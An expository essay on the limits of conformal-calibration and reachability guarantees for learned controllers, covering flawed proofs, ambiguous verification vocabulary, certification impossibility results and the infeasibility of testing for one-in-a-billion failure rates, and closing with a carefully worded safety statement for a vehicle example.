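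In the theorem, this is a probability over random starting states. But the reachable tube already includes the runs from all of those states, so the event doesn't depend on which one is drawn, and once the threshold is fixed, the containment is either true or false.

The proof, in the paper's appendix, begins with the correct bound for a new random start. The next step is the raffle mistake of inferring that if the difference for any one trajectory meets the required confidence, the set of all trajectories meets it too. The proof of Theorem 2, for bounds on the controller's actions, contains the same step.

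Two later proofs add errors of their own:

- Theorem 4 covers several small controllers, one for each part of the starting set. Its proof needs every part's tube to be contained, but it writes the union of these events, which occurs as soon as one of them does.
- Theorem 3 states that all the starts declared safe are truly safe with probability at least 1 − α. Its proof appeals to the independence of the regions. But even if each region's tube were contained with probability 95%, independence would give only 0.95⁶⁴, or 3.8%, for the 64 regions of the pendulum task (our calculation).

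A simple case shows how wrong the all-runs statement can be. Suppose 4% of the starting points in a region lead to trajectories that differ from the model's by the same large distance, and the rest differ by less. The inflated tube contains every run only if the threshold reaches that large distance. With 60 calibration runs, at least three must come from the bad 4% for this to happen. The table shows how often the threshold is large enough at α = 0.05 (our calculations).

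| Calibration runs | Threshold | Chance that the tube contains every run |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3rd-largest distance | 43% |
| 600 | 30th-largest | 13% |
| 6,000 | 300th-largest | below 0.01% |

Theorem 1 would require at least 95% in every row. More data makes the results worse because the threshold settles at the distance that exactly 5% of runs exceed, and the bad starts make up only 4%. The statement about one random run holds in every row.

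Using the largest distance as the threshold would help in this case, since 60 runs include at least one bad start 91% of the time. But that figure would fall to 6% if only 0.1% of starts were bad, and nobody knows the share of bad starts in advance.

The experiments in *Bridging Dimensions* are consistent with the reading about single runs. On the mountain car task with trajectory-based inflation, 96.2% of the cells that passed verification were truly safe with one small controller, and 97.9% with several. Both figures are above 95%, but the remaining cells passed verification even though at least one of ten simulated runs from each missed the goal. Across three tasks and four versions of the method, the published share of verified cells that were truly safe is below 100% in seven of the twelve cases, so in those seven the set declared safe included unsafe starts. If Theorem 3 were right,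 this should happen in at most about one case in twenty. Seven in twelve is far more than that, although the cases share controllers and data and so are not independent tests.

Geng and colleagues use the weaker reading when they discuss these results. They write that α = 0.05 sets the minimum share of truly safe cells at 95%, which allows one verified cell in twenty to be unsafe. Calibration does not quite guarantee even this, because it averages over all cells, not just those that pass. They list as a limitation that sampling from a fixed distribution "downgrades the exhaustive guarantees of formal verification". They suggest that a future solver might compare the two controllers exhaustively, which would justify the all-runs statement.

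Theorem 1 needs only a small change to be correct. In the corrected version, a run from a start drawn at random from the region stays inside the inflated tube with probability at least 1 − α, averaged over calibration draws. Because the systems in the paper are deterministic and the starts are uniform, the starts from which runs leave the tube make up, on average, at most 5% of the region's volume.

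### Words with two meanings

The vocabulary of verification makes it easy to mistake a probabilistic guarantee for a proof. A verification tool is sound if its computed set contains every reachable state. The abstract of *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* uses the phrase "sound probabilistic safety guarantees", where "sound" can only mean that a bound on a probability is valid. Two sentences later, it uses the phrase "strongest provable safety guarantees" to describe the learned controllers, without the word "probabilistic".

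"Provable" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a statement about a probability has been proved, as in split conformal prediction, or that a system has been proved safe.

"Verified" usually describes a yes-or-no result. The algorithm in *Bridging Dimensions* returns a set of safe starting states and a set of unsafe ones, with no probability attached to either, so anyone who reports only the two sets leaves out the 5%.

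"Confidence" is the most confusing of these words. Statisticians normally use it for 1 − δ, the share of calibration draws that give an adequate bound. Many papers on conformal methods use it for 1 − α, the chance that a new run stays inside the bound. Geng and colleagues call α the confidence and set it to 0.05, although it is the probability of failure. In ordinary speech, confidence in a vehicle means believing that it will not crash. When α and δ are both 5%, "95% confidence" could refer to either 1 − α or 1 − δ, so a reader may mistake one for the other.

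The role of chance is clear from both abstracts. One describes its framework as probabilistic, and the other mentions "statistical approximation errors" and a "high-confidence reachability guarantee". A careful reader of the full papers can work out what was sampled. Readers become likely to mistake the result for a proof when someone copies it from the paper into a safety report.

Even an ordinary proof about a program can turn out to be wrong about the program in use. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complain that nobody collects evidence on how often a "proved" property later turns out to be false. Without it, it is hard to say how much to trust a claim that a property has been proved.

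### Why more data cannot remove the probability

*Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, without a further assumption, no finite amount of data would let the engineers drop the probability altogether.

They consider a deterministic robot with a simulator, a few single-step transitions measured on the real machine, and a fixed sequence of control inputs that someone wants to check before running it. A certifier takes the simulator, the measured transitions and the control sequence, and returns either a reachable tube or no result. They call it uniformly sound if every tube it returns contains the trajectory of every system that agrees with the measurements.

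Their Theorem 1 rests on two systems that no measurement can tell apart. For the vehicle, the argument goes like this:

1. Pick a state on some run where nobody has measured anything nearby. According to the model, the fastest vehicle is at about 4.4 m and moving at 1.67 m/s after 20 steps. Suppose no measured transition began close to that combination of position and speed.
2. Imagine two vehicles that follow the model everywhere else. Near this state, one leaves the step faster than predicted by some amount a, as if it had crossed a slick patch. The other leaves it slower by a, as if the patch were sticky.
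3. Both vehicles agree with every measurement. A deterministic certifier receives the same input for both, so it must give the same answer.
4. A tube that is sound for both vehicles must contain both trajectories. Their speeds differ by 2a after the patch, and by step 50 their positions differ by 4.4a (our calculation).
5. Nothing in the data limits a. The certifier must therefore decline or return an infinitely wide tube.

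The paper states the result for isolated transitions, but the problem remains when the engineers record whole runs. Their 100 runs contain 5,000 transitions. As long as some run from the box passes through a state with no measurement near it, the patch can go there.

Huang and colleagues call the result a trilemma. A certifier can have at most two of three properties: a tube that contains the trajectory of every system consistent with the data, a tube of finite width, and no assumptions about the model's error away from the data. Conformal calibration has the last two, but its tube covers most runs instead of all of them.

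If we assume that the error is bounded and smooth, then *a* is limited and the tube can be finite. Their Theorem 2 shows that the tube still cannot be arbitrarily narrow. For a linear model, its half-width at the end of the plan must be at least *a* times the factor that converts a change at the patch into the resulting change at the end. For the vehicle, that factor is 2.2 m for each metre per second. If an unmeasured patch could change the speed by 0.1 m/s, the tube would have to extend at least 0.22 m to either side at step 50 (our calculation). For nonlinear models, the theorem subtracts from this minimum a correction that grows with *a*².

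This lower limit can be small. Huang and colleagues calculated it for all 64 admissible combinations of time step and state variable in a six-state car model. It was positive in every case, but the largest value was 0.039. Theorem 2 shows that some width is unavoidable, but a practical tube may need to be much wider than this limit.

### An assumption that data can refute but not confirm

To get a finite tube that covers every run, Huang and colleagues assume a limit on how fast the model's error can change from one state to another. Their method, ForeReach, takes a separate Lipschitz constant for each component of the error and each state or input variable. The user must supply these constants before certification, from a source other than the measured transitions, such as physical equations whose parameters lie in known ranges. Slopes between sampled points, like those Knuth and colleagues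 use, count only as candidates for these constants.

ForeReach first compares every pair of measurements. If two errors differ by more than the constants and the sensor noise allow, it rejects the constants and stops. Otherwise it uses each measurement to bound the error at other states and intersects these bounds. It then computes a zonotope tube, adding the resulting error set at every step. It certifies the plan only if the tube avoids the unsafe set and stays within the region where the user declared the constants.

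Suppose the vehicle's speed error depends only on its speed, and the engineers declare a Lipschitz constant of 0.08. With no sensor noise, they measure an error of 0.010 m/s at a speed of 1.6 m/s and 0.006 m/s at 1.7 m/s. At 1.65 m/s, the first measurement allows errors from 0.006 to 0.014 m/s and the second allows 0.002 to 0.010 m/s, so the error must lie between 0.006 and 0.010 m/s. If the second measurement had been 0.001 m/s, ForeReach would have rejected the constant, because the measurements would have differed by 0.009 m/s and the constant allows only 0.008 m/s over that distance. But the brakes in the earlier example slip only around 1.65 m/s, which affects neither measurement, so the constant passes the test and the tube is wrong.

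Huang and colleagues made this kind of mistake on purpose. The error's actual rate of change was 31.7 times the constant they declared. All the measurements were consistent with that constant, and without sensor noise ForeReach certified a plan whose real trajectory reached the obstacle. With sensor noise, the tube happened to be wide enough that ForeReach did not certify the plan. When they halved the false constant, the pairwise test detected the error, but in only 9 of 140 test conditions.

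With correct constants, the method behaved as the theory predicts. On a simple point-mass system with 100 transitions, it certified 99.8% of the safe plans that stayed near the data and none of the plans that led away from it. A baseline fitted one error bound to all the measurements and applied it everywhere. It certified all the distant plans, but its tubes contained none of the true trajectories, and half of its certificates were for unsafe plans.

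The table shows what happened on the six-state car model as the number of transitions grew.

| Measured transitions | Safe plans near the data that ForeReach certified | Trajectories away from the data that the single error bound contained |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 49.0% | 42.2% |
| 400 | 98.3% | 4.5% |

The new measurements all came from the same corridor of states. They narrowed the single error bound without adding information about plans outside the corridor, so the bound failed more often. A larger data set can thus make an unsupported claim look more precise. These failures do not contradict the theorem behind conformal prediction, because a plan that leaves the corridor is not exchangeable with measurements inside it.

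ForeReach does not use data far from the plan either, but when there is little data nearby, it declines to certify the plan instead of returning a narrow tube. In 45,000 tests on short action sequences from a learned controller, it declined 5.1% of the plans in the quarter closest to the data and 95.9% of those in the farthest quarter. Taking the same number of measurements in the regions the plans visited raised the share of safe plans it certified from 69.5% to 97.1%.

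The engineers can therefore assume that later runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs, which supports the claim about most runs, or they can assume a limit on how the model's error varies, which supports a claim about all runs. Measurements can show that either assumption is false, for example if the residuals rise steadily as the brakes wear, but they cannot establish that the brakes will behave the same way next month or that no slick patch lies between two measured states.

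### From most runs to nearly all states

Engineers can also turn a claim about most runs into a claim about all reachable states if they know enough about the real system. For deterministic systems without outside inputs, *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* shows that this works under the same conditions that its sample counts require: no thin spikes in the set of starting states, a minimum probability density, and Lipschitz dynamics.

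These conditions give the neighbourhood of every reachable state a minimum probability. Let R be the radius of a ball with the same volume as the set of starts, ρ the minimum density as a fraction of the uniform density, and L the Lipschitz constant. Any ball of radius r around a reachable state at time T then contains at least

ρ (r / (2 e^(LT) R))^d

of the probability, where d is the number of state variables. (The result applies as long as r is not too large.) If a computed set stays further than r from some reachable state, it misses that whole ball. A set that misses less probability than the formula gives must therefore come within r of every reachable state. Enlarging it by r would then cover them all.

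The required miscoverage is very small. When starting states are uniformly distributed, LT = 1 and r is a tenth of R, the set may miss at most 0.034% of the probability with two state variables, and a fraction of about 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ with twelve. With 5% miscoverage and two state variables, the formula only guarantees that every reachable state lies within about 1.2R of the set (our calculations).

The paper's experiments show the same difficulty. The researchers estimated the reachable sets of simulated robot arms from random runs. According to their fitted trend, taking ten times as many samples reduces the largest gap by about 48% for an arm with four state variables, but only 32% for one with eight. Choosing the starting states to find extreme outcomes raised these reductions to 56% and 40%.

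They also tested a system whose speed grows with the square of its position, which has no global Lipschitz constant. When the starting states formed a star-shaped set, the estimate almost stopped improving as they added samples. The conditions that would exclude such cases concern the real system and its starting distribution, so the vehicle's engineers would have to know from physics that those conditions hold, or assume that they do.

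### Failure rates of one in a billion

Guaranteeing a very small failure probability takes a very large number of calibration runs. Aviation commonly requires critical equipment to have a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the engineers set α = 10⁻⁹ for a single run, they would need 999,999,999 calibration runs before the marginal threshold became finite. For 95% confidence in the threshold they actually get, they would need about three billion. At five seconds per run, one vehicle would take 158 years to make the first billion runs and 475 years to make all three billion (our calculations).

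Engineers met this problem long before conformal prediction became popular. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in about 10¹⁰ hours, so testing one copy until it fails would take over 1.1 million years. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel until the first failure would take 114 years. A single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate, so a useful test would have to run even longer.

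Butler and Finelli considered whether testers could extrapolate instead. Reliability growth models use the failures found so far to predict how rarely a program will fail after further repairs. Butler and Finelli fitted one to test data from six programs. To predict a rate as low as required, testers would first have to find many more bugs, and waiting for the last of these alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. The engineers could also fit a curve to their 100 residuals and read off a one-in-a-billion value, but the answer would depend almost entirely on the shape they assumed for the part of the curve where they had no data.

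Systems that act rarely and are quick to test are an exception. If a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that 16 days of testing would be enough. Flight control software receives ten inputs a second or more.

Simulation makes large numbers of runs practical. Littlewood and Strigini, looking back after twenty years, agree that fast computers have changed what testers can do. They add that there are then other things to doubt, for example whether the test equipment and the program that judges the results are trustworthy. For the vehicle, the doubt is about the simulator. If the total variation distance between simulated and real runs may reach α, the simulated runs give no bound. At α = 10⁻⁹, the engineers would therefore have to know that the simulator assigns every event its true probability to within 10⁻⁹. Checking this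 would take about as many real runs as the simulation was meant to replace.

Other doubts also matter more than the sampling error at this level. An engineer might be 99% sure that the tube is correct and that the brakes have not changed since calibration. No number of runs can raise confidence in the combined claim above the confidence in these assumptions. Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend stating how confident one is in a claim, and including doubts about assumptions in that confidence. They also distinguish evidence that a system is free of faults from evidence that it fails at or below some rate. The reachability proof is closer to the first kind, since it excludes every violation by the model. The calibration runs are evidence of the second kind, and 100 of them can support a failure rate of at most a few percent.

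### A statement for the vehicle

A short summary can still be correct: "With 95% confidence, at least 95% of runs like those tested stay short of the wall for the first five seconds." The phrase "like those tested" is its weak point, and the full statement has to spell out what it means.

Suppose the engineers made their 100 runs independently on a dry track, drew the starting positions and speeds uniformly from the box, and measured positions exactly. They set α = δ = 5% and used the second-largest residual. A safety report could then state their result as follows.

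The engineers proved that the learned model stays below 8.2 m for 50 steps, or five seconds, from every starting position between 0 and 0.25 m and every starting speed between 2.3 and 2.5 m/s. They then measured the difference between vehicle and model in 100 independent runs on a dry track, all with the same controller and with starts drawn uniformly from those ranges. Before looking at these runs, they fixed the model, the definition of the error and the rule for choosing the threshold, and they used the runs for nothing else. The largest error was 1.7 m and the second-largest, which they used as the threshold, was 1.6 m. Adding 1.6 m to the model's 8.2 m gives 9.8 m, and the wall is at 10 m. With 95% confidence over the choice of the 100 calibration runs (δ = 5%), at least 95% of future runs from the same distribution (α = 5%) stay below 9.8 m throughout the five seconds. The remaining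 runs, up to one in twenty, may go further, and the engineers have no bound on how far. The 95% figures do not apply to a wet track, a different controller, worn brakes, a different distribution of starts or any time after five seconds.
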